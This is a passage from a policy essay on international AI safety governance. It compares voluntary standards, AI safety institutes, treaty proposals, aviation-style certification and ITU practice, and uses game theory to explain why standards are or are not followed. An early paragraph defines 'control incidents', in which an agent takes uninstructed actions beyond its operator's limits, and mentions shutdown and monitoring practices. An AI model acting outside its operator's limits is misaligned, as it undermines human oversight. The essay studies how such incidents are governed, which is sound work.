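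The network's document builds on a US draft that NIST opened for comment until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's office for testing advanced models and the US counterpart of the safety institutes. The centre has since changed its name, after an executive order required agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

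In October 2026 the centre and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their central term, a "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, so the term covers only cases where the agent itself departed from its task.

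Under the voluntary practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should let an agent reach only approved network addresses, have outside auditors assess their controls, and prepare shutdown policies. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the monitoring and shutdown systems work. They should also share details of incidents and near misses with the government, though this too is voluntary.

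These practices apply inside the lab, where Cihon had thought a safety standard unlikely. He has since joined the US centre, and Raunak and Cihon (2026) set out the problem in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May, five months before the practices appeared. The practices address the gap he identified in detail, but they are voluntary.

### Narrow membership and borrowed power

The network has far fewer members than the ITU and does not include China, home to some leading developers. In November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to develop and follow common technical standards, but the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

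Working through experts does not keep politics out either. NIST said the US centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so Fort's objection to the ITU's political setting also applies to the institutes, though less strongly.

Supporters can reply that a narrow group only has to produce the first draft. Once the group has shown that a method works, ISO, the IEC or the ITU can take it up and give every member country a say. Adoption would also give the text more weight in trade law, because the World Trade Organization recognises those three bodies. However, countries that had no part in the draft may want to reopen it, which would use up much of the time saved.

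The institutes' lack of legal power is a more serious problem. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that the first ones, in the UK, the US and Japan, had no regulatory powers. By May 2026 all five major US developers had agreed to let the US centre test their models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). But these agreements were voluntary, and the centre had no permanent basis in law.

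That gave it little protection over the next few months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre also played only a minor part in the government's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, although it seems to have tested at least one of them days before. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times the funding and appears to have more influence within its government. An institute's authority seems to depend heavily on whether ministers want to listen to it.

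The best reply is that enforcement is a job for governments, as standards officials say of their own texts. A government can enforce an institute's guidance as easily as an ISO standard. Australia announced a plan of this kind in November 2026. A new regulator would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for breaches, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds that would decide which companies are covered.

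## The case for binding rules first

A law like the one Australia plans binds developers in one country. Some researchers want similar obligations between states to come before the standards. States would first agree on what developers must do, how inspectors will check compliance, and what happens to those who break the rules. Standards would then supply the technical detail, as an annex to the rules.

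### The argument for obligations

Safety work takes time and money, so a developer or country that skips it can get ahead of competitors that do it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found this concern behind many of them. If the concern is justified, a voluntary standard will fail where it matters most, because the developers most tempted to cut corners can ignore it.

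National laws are not enough, because harm from AI can cross borders. People can use a model from almost anywhere, and thieves can copy it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could also release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it. One country with weak rules can therefore put others at risk.

Obligations are only useful if somebody can check that they are met. Training the most advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes checking easier. Governments can trace the chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, and tracking devices built into chips the least feasible.

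These methods can reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not whether the model is safe. Inspectors would need tests to determine that, and the British AI safety institute has said its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty would not remove this problem, which standards bodies face too.

The last premise is that penalties change what states do. Both groups of researchers cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their intended effects. The exceptions tended to be trade and finance treaties with some means of enforcement. This is good evidence for penalties, but it also suggests that a binding text is not enough on its own.

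### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Two of them work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers would have to stop work on such a model if auditors found its risk unacceptable.

AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as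 civilian ones, and its proponents think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

Standards have a small role in this plan. They could inform the treaty's provisions, but Scholefield and colleagues think experts may have to write the standards outside the established international bodies to save time. On this view, the ITU might not write the annex.

No institute can now force a pause, so that power would be a very large change. The treaty would also leave enforcement to each government, and it proposes no penalty for one that refuses to act. The plan is therefore much stronger on checking whether states follow the rules than on responding when they break them.

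### How aviation enforces its standards

Civil aviation has a solution to that problem. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), a treaty that took effect in 1947, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency like the ITU. ICAO's elected Council of states adopts standards on matters such as airworthiness and pilots' licences, and issues them as annexes to the treaty. Because the Council votes, one government cannot block a standard, although it can on the ITU's slow route.

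Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard when full compliance is impracticable, but the state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When ICAO amends a standard, states that do not change their rules have sixty days to give notice. ICAO then informs every other state. The duty to notify covers Standards but not the softer Recommended Practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. So even in aviation, a "binding" standard often means that a state must either comply or report that it doesn't. The rules of the air are stricter over the high seas, where the treaty's own rules apply.

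ICAO also audits governments on whether they can properly oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes each state's level of compliance. By January 2025 it had carried out such work in 187 member states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

The results are mixed. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* reports that the average state scored 66.3 per cent between 2015 and 2018 for putting an effective oversight system in place. That figure is old, but ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report*, which covers 2022 to 2024, still describes challenges states face in overseeing safety effectively.

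Other states impose the penalties. The convention obliges a country to recognise foreign certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can also bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China and the European Union have related rules. Shipping is similar. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that do not comply.

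Like the ITU, ICAO therefore cannot fine anyone. Standards officials are right that a standards body can leave enforcement to governments. But in aviation, governments have treaty obligations to one another, and audits show which governments are not meeting them.

The ITU has binding rules for radio, but no comparable rules support its Recommendations. A state does not have to announce that it is ignoring one, and the ITU does not audit national regulators to see whether they apply them. A country does not lose access to foreign markets if its regulator fails to apply them. The main penalty for ignoring a Recommendation is trouble connecting to other networks, but an unsafe AI model could still work well with other people's software.

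### Certifying regulators

Trager and colleagues want to copy the aviation system for civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them.

The organisation could require each country to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
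- companies that train models above a certain size;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to another. Under such laws, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it.

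Certifying countries is also meant to protect secrets. Each government would inspect its own leading labs, so foreign inspectors would not need to see how the most advanced models work. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

The comparison with aviation has two difficulties. The first is that an airport can refuse to let an aircraft land, but software can cross a border unnoticed. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to cope with this. The second, more serious difficulty is that market penalties work best on countries that need access to someone else's market. The United States can ground a small country's airline with little harm to itself. It is harder to see who would shut out the United States or China, which both have leading developers and huge markets. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of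 even a few key markets could unravel the strongest version of their proposal, and note that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation.

One advantage of the plan is that countries could start it without a treaty, by writing the same conditions into their own trade laws. Trager and colleagues point out that ISO and the body that manages internet domain names were not created by treaty either. This approach partly answers Lamanauskas and other officials who doubt that a binding global framework is achievable, because companies would face legally binding rules even if their governments had signed nothing.

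### Is an agreement possible?

Governments have already negotiated one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, the European Union and 18 countries had signed it, including some outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), none of the signatories had ratified the treaty, so it was not yet binding on any of them.

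The convention is weak evidence that states would agree to a safety treaty. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and deliberately avoids the technical details of AI. It shows that a fairly large group of states can agree on a text about AI, but not that they would accept limits on how developers train their models.

The United States and China matter more. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, China's foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These official statements commit the two governments only to communicate. Trump told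 reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

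The two governments have put a channel and a dialogue in writing. The guardrails and the military promise rest on officials' statements, and neither came with a published way to check it. These steps show that the two countries will discuss the dangers of AI, so flat claims that no agreement is possible seem too strong. But they fall far short of a treaty that could stop an American or Chinese company from training a model.

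Some developers have also become more open to limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (November 2026) reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

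This proposal helps the political case for binding rules because it suggests that at least one leading developer would accept a limit if its competitors did too, as one would expect if competition is the problem. But it proposes an agreement between labs and does not bind any of them. Altman and Brockman had gone further in 2023, when they suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

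### Delay, absent states and outdated rules

Even a successful treaty can take decades to work. The aviation convention took effect in 1947, but ICAO did not start its audit programme until 1999, and the audits at first covered only three of the treaty's annexes, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2016 2018*. An AI treaty that took fifty years to start inspections would be useless. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could settle the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit and set the standards later. That seems very optimistic for a body that would restrict trade between rival powers.

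The same researchers suggest starting with a smaller group of countries, which could move faster. But the group may leave out a country with leading developers. Its members would then bear the burden of the rules while a competitor outside did not, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve. Import bans would put some pressure on the outsider, but only if the members' markets were large enough that losing them would matter.

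A treaty can also lock in a bad rule. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so a threshold that seems cautious when states sign could soon be too high to cover dangerous models. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computing used after the initial training.

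The usual remedy is to keep such numbers out of the main text. Under one proposal, the treaty's members would review the threshold at least once a year, while two other researchers think regulators may need to revise it every couple of months. Another option is a framework convention, in which states first agree on aims and procedures and then add detailed protocols, as they did for climate change. This is more flexible, but the first agreement may be so vague that it changes little. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour the approach for AI, would therefore list the expected protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

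Other researchers would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes, because they expect treaty negotiations to be very slow while the great powers compete. They think non-binding agreements could prepare the way for binding ones. Scholefield and colleagues are less patient, but they accept that the public and politicians may support a treaty only after AI has done visible harm. In the meantime, they want governments to make companies report such incidents and to require audits of developers' security and risk management.

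## Why ITU Recommendations are followed, and when they are ignored

Supporters of a treaty expect AI developers to ignore a voluntary safety standard once it becomes expensive. Supporters of standards bodies reply that most of the world's networks follow ITU Recommendations, although the ITU cannot punish an operator that ignores them. Both may be right, because whether people follow a voluntary rule depends heavily on what they lose by breaking it.

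### Coordination problems and prisoners' dilemmas

Political scientists distinguish coordination problems from prisoners' dilemmas. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to do what the others do, and the difficulty is agreeing on what that is. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone breaks it than if everyone follows it.

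Abbott and Snidal (2000; journal version 2001), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, applied this distinction to international standards. They linked coordination to network effects, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the prisoners' dilemma to side effects such as pollution, where one party's choices impose costs on others. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already criticised treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Roberts and Ziosi drew on the distinction in their work on AI.

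Suppose two phone operators must choose between two protocols, the technical rules that let their equipment exchange calls. Each gets a payoff of 4 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't, because their customers then cannot call each other. Once both use the same protocol, neither will switch alone, because its payoff would fall to 0. A standards body only has to pick a protocol, no matter which, and nobody has to inspect or fine the operators.

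Now suppose that two AI developers can each take a precaution, such as a month of extra testing, that gives both of them a benefit of 2 but causes the one taking it a loss of 3. Both might benefit because, for example, an accident at one company could turn the public against both. If both take the precaution, each gains 2 twice and loses 3, which leaves 1. If only one takes it, that developer gains 2 and loses 3, which leaves −1, and the other gains 2 and loses nothing.

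| | Developer B takes the precaution | Developer B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A takes the precaution** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **Developer A skips it** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A developer always gets 1 more by skipping the precaution: 2 instead of 1 if the other developer complies, and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. So both skip and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had complied. Publishing a standard that recommends the precaution doesn't change these payoffs.

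A penalty can change them if the expected penalty, the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds 1. Better detection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must be more than 4, but if they catch one in a hundred, it must be more than 100.

Adding developers increases the loss but doesn't reduce the temptation to skip precautions. If ten developers each take precautions that benefit all ten, each gets 17, but any one of them could get 18 by skipping its own.

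Repetition can help, because if the two developers face the same choice every year, each can threaten to stop complying as soon as the other does. Cheating then earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, while complying earns 1 every year. Complying is the better choice as long as there is more than a 50 per cent chance each year that the game will continue. But the threat works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and neither believes that being first will end the race.

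*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI labs and concludes that voluntary safety standards will fail because breaking them is always the better choice. It adds that labs would still be under pressure to be first even if the technical problem of making AI safe were solved. Its argument rests on assumed incentives, not on measurements of what labs gain by skipping particular precautions. Some precautions probably benefit the developer more than skipping them would, and the developer will take those anyway.

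### Phone numbers, certificates and video

International telephone numbering is close to a pure coordination problem. Under Recommendation E.164, an international number has at most 15 digits, starting with a country code, followed by digits that route the call to a network and a subscriber. According to CADE's *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services* (2026), compliance is voluntary but the system is widely used. A country that issued 20-digit numbers would mostly hurt its own residents, because foreign networks might be unable to connect calls to them.

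Governments will probably find the latest version easier to follow than it was to agree on, because they all need to use the same numbering plan even if they want different versions of it. ITU's *Executive summary of the SG2 meeting* (2025) records that the study group put off approving a revision in September 2025 because its experts considered the comments from Malta, Russia, Sweden and the UK too fundamental. The group approved a new text the following February.

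X.509, a joint standard of the ITU, ISO and the IEC, shows where this kind of self-enforcement stops. It sets the format of digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website, such as a bank's, is genuine. The ITU first published it in 1988 and had issued nine editions by October 2019. Websites have a strong reason to use this format because browsers could not read a private one.

The format cannot guarantee that the company issuing a certificate checked who was asking for it. A careless issuer saves money, while the harm falls on other companies' customers. ICANNWiki describes how browsers and operating systems carry lists of issuers to trust, and how an industry forum sets rules for issuing certificates. If the main browser makers drop an issuer from their lists, its certificates become almost worthless. The penalty for carelessness therefore comes from companies that control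 access to users, not from the ITU.

Coordination can also keep people on an old standard. An improved Recommendation can go largely unused for years because everybody's equipment already works with the old one, as has happened with video. According to the ITU, its H.264 format accounted for over 80 per cent of web video when the ITU gave first-stage approval to a successor that needed half as much data. Newer formats, including a later one from the ITU, have spread slowly. Streaming Media's *The State of the Video Codec Market 2025* (2025) finds that only the largest streaming companies adopt a new format to save bandwidth or improve quality, while most others do so only to enter a new market. The ITU was still revising H.264 in *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (2026).

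### How OSI lost to the internet

The ITU has also been on the losing side of a contest between interconnection standards. In the late 1970s, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a large family of standards for linking computers, which it developed with the CCITT, then the ITU's standards committee. OSI's rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet runs.

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces the rivalry to 1975, when an informal group of network researchers asked the CCITT to adopt a design in which each packet of data travels independently through the network. Telephone engineers dominated the committee, which rejected the design as too risky and untested. One of the proposers, Vint Cerf, gave up on international committees and developed TCP/IP with the US Defense Department's research agency. Others went to ISO and started OSI.

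OSI then had to satisfy both computer engineers, who wanted packets to travel separately, and telephone engineers, who wanted something more like a phone call, with a connection set up in advance. The committees included both options, which made the standards larger and more complicated. Russell also describes how IBM's representatives steered the discussions to suit the company's business. The basic model became an international standard in 1984, and the detailed standards followed.

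Governments strongly supported OSI. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI products from August 1990. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide to the rule, calls it "compulsory and binding" for new network purchases and major upgrades. The internet's government-funded backbone was closed to commercial traffic until 1992, so businesses that wanted to link different makers' computers had few alternatives to OSI.

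The order still failed. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022) quotes a history in which many network administrators kept running TCP/IP, on the grounds that the rule covered what agencies bought, not what they used. Tech Monitor reported that observers believed most of the OSI technology bought under the rule was never unwrapped. That is hearsay, but officials had clearly lost confidence in the policy. In September 1994 NIST proposed to drop the requirement, according to the official notice that Medin sent to colleagues in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (1994). An expert panel had advised agencies to consider technical merit and the market as well as a protocol's official status.

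Russell mainly blames the open committee procedure, which gave every interested party a chance to delay or complicate the work. In *OSI*, an engineer's comment on Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) accepts most of this account but adds that TCP/IP had a head start in users. Slow committees gave TCP/IP time to extend that lead. Suppose two organisations share TCP/IP and each get a benefit of 4. Each would get 5 if both moved to OSI, but one that moved alone would get 0, so both may stay with TCP/IP even if OSI is better.

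The US government did once succeed in forcing a change of protocol. On 1 January 1983, the Defense Department's research agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The later purchasing rule carried no such threat, and an agency could comply by buying the required products and never using them. A rule that AI developers must buy an audit or hold a certificate might fail in the same way.

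OSI's defeat also suggests that operators follow a Recommendation because the people they want to reach are using it, more than out of deference to the ITU. When those people use something else, neither the ITU's approval nor a government order to buy compliant products helps much.

### Misused phone numbers

Everyone benefits from following the standard format for phone numbers, but some people profit from misusing the numbers. A fraudster can display somebody else's number to the person receiving the call, known as spoofing, or take a range of numbers that belongs to another country and earn money from calls to it. The victims bear most of the cost, while a company that carries the calls may earn a fee and has less reason to check for fraud.

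The ITU's response is Recommendation E.156, which covers reports of misused numbers. According to ITU's *Misuse of E.164 numbering resources*, the study group first approved it in 2006, after learning of software that secretly connected people to the internet through international numbers. The group approved a revision in September 2025. ITU (2025) explains in its summary that the standardization director's powers depend on how much responsibility the ITU has for the numbers.

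ITU (2025), in a circular to members that December, distinguished three cases:

- The ITU assigns some numbers itself, such as those beginning +800 or +883. Complaints about these can go to the director.
- Governments assign most numbers, such as the Swiss ones beginning +41. A victim should contact the company involved, if possible, and the government of the country where the misuse seems to have started or come to light.
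- Some codes, such as +999, belong to nobody. For complaints, the director counts as the holder.

The ITU posts the reports of misused numbers it receives to a mailing list for members, so that operators can avoid routing calls to those numbers. An earlier ITU guide stated that the organization's standardization office "will not intervene" in disputes over numbers assigned to states. Sharing these warnings is better than nothing, but it falls far short of enforcement.

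The ITU has been a victim of this weakness. From mid-March 2019, unknown callers outside Switzerland displayed one of its Geneva office numbers while phoning people in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Europe, who saw a missed call and rang back. The ITU's *Report on Numbering Misuse* (2019) records 301 such calls from 46 countries in about a week. The ITU asked its phone company and the Swiss regulator for help, but neither could trace the callers because no Swiss operator had carried the fake calls. The ITU ended up sending outside callers to a recorded menu.

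The same report describes a harsher response to number fraud in Seychelles. By April 2019, 72 websites were advertising 3,731 Seychelles numbers for premium-rate services, and a local operator found that most international carriers had blocked a range it was trying to use legitimately. The carriers had acted to protect themselves without waiting for the ITU.

The ITU has real power only over the numbers it assigns. In September 2025, the study group decided to take numbers back from any holder that had not paid its membership fees in full by 31 March, and began this process against one company. It also delayed an application from SpaceX until new criteria were ready. These companies want numbers that only the ITU can give them, but AI developers need nothing comparable from the ITU to train or sell a model.

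Phone companies have followed the ITU's numbering plan for decades, but fraud remains a large problem. Europol's *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing* puts losses from spoofed calls at about €850 million a year worldwide, and BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, reports that misuse of numbers has increased significantly. In *Call Traceback and Number Identification*, a Europol presentation to regulators, Kaehl (2026) called for phone companies to be legally required to check how callers use numbers, and for clear rules on who must block a call. The trade site Commsrisk maintains that many countries have already reduced scams by blocking calls from abroad that display a domestic number.

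### The treaty that 55 delegations did not sign

In 2012, ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. The problem was disagreement about what the rules were for, not cheating. Some governments wanted the treaty to cover communications over the internet, while others feared this would justify more state control. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)* reports that 89 of the 144 delegations with voting rights signed the new text. Those that refused objected that provisions on subjects such as security and spam could apply to the internet, although the treaty did not mention it.

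Both versions of the treaty are now in force. The 1988 version still governs relations between a country that accepted the new one and a country that did not. A country therefore had very little to lose by rejecting the revision, because it would keep its phone and internet connections. In the operators' game, this would be like choosing a different protocol and still getting a payoff of 4.

In *The New International Telecommunication Regulations and the Internet*, Hill (2014) argues that much of the criticism of the treaty was unjustified. Hill led the ITU staff who worked on the substance of the negotiations, so he is partly defending a text he helped to prepare. In a mostly admiring foreword to the book, the law professor Rolf Weber still calls the result of the negotiations unsatisfactory and complains of vague terms such as "security".

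Abbott and Snidal's typology covers such disputes. It separates coordination from the prisoners' dilemma, and it also separates physical or technological side effects from those that arise when governments make public policy. A mismatch between two modems is technological, while one country's rules on internet security can affect another country's companies and citizens even if all the equipment works. The Dubai conference suggests that the ITU's usual incentives are weak once a negotiation turns to such policy.

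There is some similar evidence from AI. *Both eyes open*, a 2023 paper on AI regulation, cites research by Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, who found that technical AI standards had been successfully adopted but ethical ones had not. She attributed this partly to countries' different values and partly to the temptation to free-ride on others' work. The paper accepts the first explanation but argues that her data give little support to the second. If so, penalties alone would not get an ethical standard adopted, because governments would first have to agree on what to penalise.

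### Which AI standards would enforce themselves?

Proposed AI standards can be sorted the same way, by what a developer would lose by ignoring them if no authority acted. The classifications below rest on judgements about incentives, because most of these standards are too new to have a record of compliance.

| Proposed standard | What a developer loses by ignoring it | Likely to spread without penalties? |
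|---|---|---|
| A way for AI agents to prove who operates them | Access to websites and services that check | Yes, once enough services check |
| A record of how someone made an image or video | Compatibility with software that reads the record | Partly |
| A common format for safety test results | Some ease in dealing with customers | Partly |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Little, and it may gain customers | No |
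| Safeguards while a model is in training | Little that outsiders can see | No |

An identity standard for AI agents resembles X.509. An agent that books a flight or pays a bill has to use other companies' systems, and those companies want to know who is responsible if something goes wrong. If large banks and shops accepted only one form of identification, developers would have a strong reason to use it. The ITU already has a group working on AI agents, and its experience should be most useful on subjects like this.

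However, identification would not make the agent safe. Caller numbers have had a common format for decades, yet fraudsters still falsify them. Somebody would have to check the operators behind the agents and withdraw identification from those that abused it. A body that issued the identifiers itself could at least withdraw them, as the ITU can with the numbers it assigns.

Content provenance, a record of where an image, video or text came from and whether AI helped to make it, has a similar weakness. Camera makers, software companies and social networks all benefit from a format they can all read. A news agency may want the record to prove its photographs are real, but a forger will leave it off. The standard would have more force if audiences or platforms distrusted anything without a record, but this is difficult while most honest material has none.

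Developers lack even this partial incentive to adopt limits on dangerous capabilities. An unsafe model works with other software as well as a safe one does, and a developer that removes a dangerous ability might lose some legitimate scientific customers. The AI developers' game describes this case fairly well.

Safeguards in training are also hard for outsiders to see. A phone operator that uses the wrong protocol finds out at once, as does anyone who tries to call its customers. A lab that leaves an experimental agent without proper monitoring may see no consequences for months. Because detection is unlikely, the penalty would have to be very large, by the arithmetic above. With inspections, a smaller penalty would be enough.

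A standard can sometimes serve both safety and interconnection. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, recall the great fire of Baltimore, when crews from other cities arrived to help and could not attach their hoses to the local hydrants. A standard for hose connectors saves lives, and every fire service has its own reason to follow it. A shared format for reporting AI incidents could be a modest equivalent. It would let labs and governments use one another's warnings, but it would not oblige a lab to report an embarrassing incident.

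### Could buyers, insurers or courts supply the incentive?

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that connection is only one reason to comply. Cihon lists others, including pressure from large customers and protection in lawsuits. Büthe and Mattli add demand from consumers. Someone buying a gas stove, for example, wants to know that heat will not make the parts expand and cause a leak. They think good product standards can even make some safety regulation unnecessary.

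In the AI developers' game, any reward for compliance worth more than 1 would be enough. A customer might pay a higher price, or an insurer might charge a lower premium. But a developer that skips the precaution loses the reward only if somebody finds out. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the reward has to be worth more than 4, as a fine would. Private pressure therefore needs reliable tests and inspections as much as public enforcement does.

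The gas stove is also an unusually favourable example, because a faulty stove endangers the buyer's own kitchen. A company that buys an AI model has similar reasons to care whether the model leaks confidential files or gives wrong answers, but much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Buyers could therefore support many AI standards on reliability and security while doing little about the harms that most worry supporters of a treaty.

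Courts and insurers can make the developer pay for some of those wider harms. If victims can sue, the developer has to consider damage to people who are not its customers, and its insurer will want precautions. A standard may help by giving courts a benchmark for the developer's conduct. Liability should work best for fairly common accidents that victims can trace to a particular product. Insurers have little experience from which to price a rare catastrophe, and courts cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay, so harm beyond that amount does not add to the expected penalty.

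Even without a lawsuit, a developer can lose customers, employees and political goodwill within days of a public failure. But this again gives developers a reason to avoid visible failures, which is only partly the same as being careful. Reputation is probably the weakest of the four pressures inside a lab, because an unreleased model has no customers.

The dilemma may also be too pessimistic. Suppose each developer is so worried about a disaster that skipping the precaution while the other complies is worth only 0.5 to it, not 2. If the other complies, complying too is now the better choice, because it is worth 1. Skipping is still better if the other skips. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will comply if it is confident that the other will. A standard and a credible way to see who follows it could then be enough, without fines.

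*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) accepts that no arrangement can guarantee compliance without enforcement. But it argues that partial coordination still helps by reducing uncertainty about how others will respond, and that an imperfect arrangement soon is better than a perfect one later. This is good advice in an assurance game, but in a prisoners' dilemma, a developer that learns its rival is being careful still gains by skipping the precaution.

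It is hard to tell whether frontier developers are in an assurance game or a prisoners' dilemma. OpenAI's recent proposal for shared limits fits an assurance game, but a developer in a prisoners' dilemma would also want its competitors limited. Better evidence would come from what a lab did after confirming that its rivals were taking a burdensome precaution. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that joint safety testing and information sharing could reduce the risks from competition. Both would also help labs see what their rivals are doing. But he warns that labs may avoid such cooperation, even when clearly beneficial, for fear of breaking American competition law.

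## How a voluntary standard becomes law

Customers, insurers and courts can put some pressure on a developer, but a government can make a standard compulsory. It rarely has to copy out the text, because a law or treaty can cite the standard and require people to follow it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The legal force comes entirely from the document that cites the standard, so the same Recommendation can be compulsory in one country and optional in another.

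### How the radio treaty cites Recommendations

The Radio Regulations, an ITU treaty, have the most developed system for making voluntary Recommendations binding. Under the current text of Resolution 27, ITU's *Use of incorporation by reference in the Radio Regulations* (2019), a Recommendation that the treaty cites in mandatory terms has "the same treaty status" as the treaty itself.

The wording of a treaty's citation determines whether a Recommendation becomes binding. A mandatory reference must use the word "shall" and name the exact edition, such as M.541-8, where the 8 is the edition number. If only part of a Recommendation is suitable for a treaty, the conference should cite only that part. A reference with "should" or "may" leaves the Recommendation voluntary and can cite the most recent version. Some older provisions did not make clear whether their references were mandatory, and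 the resolution asks governments to propose clearer wording.

A Recommendation can also become binding through a chain of references. If a treaty provision with the word "shall" cites a conference resolution, and that resolution makes a mandatory reference to a Recommendation, the Recommendation is binding too. Conferences are supposed to use incorporation sparingly, though. They may consider only texts relevant to their agenda items, and they should write short material into the treaty itself.

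Study groups can revise a Recommendation at any time, but the old edition continues to bind states until a world radiocommunication conference agrees to cite the new one in the treaty. Before each conference, the radio sector's assembly lists the cited Recommendations that have changed, and the conference decides whether to update each reference.

The resolution's stated reason is that governments need time to examine what a change would do. States also consented to a particular text, and if every later edition bound them automatically, a study group could in effect amend a treaty. Governments still worry about this. The Uganda Communications Commission's *National Preparatory Committee Towards WRC-27 Agenda Item Brief* lists avoiding automatic regulatory changes among the challenges for the 2027 conference.

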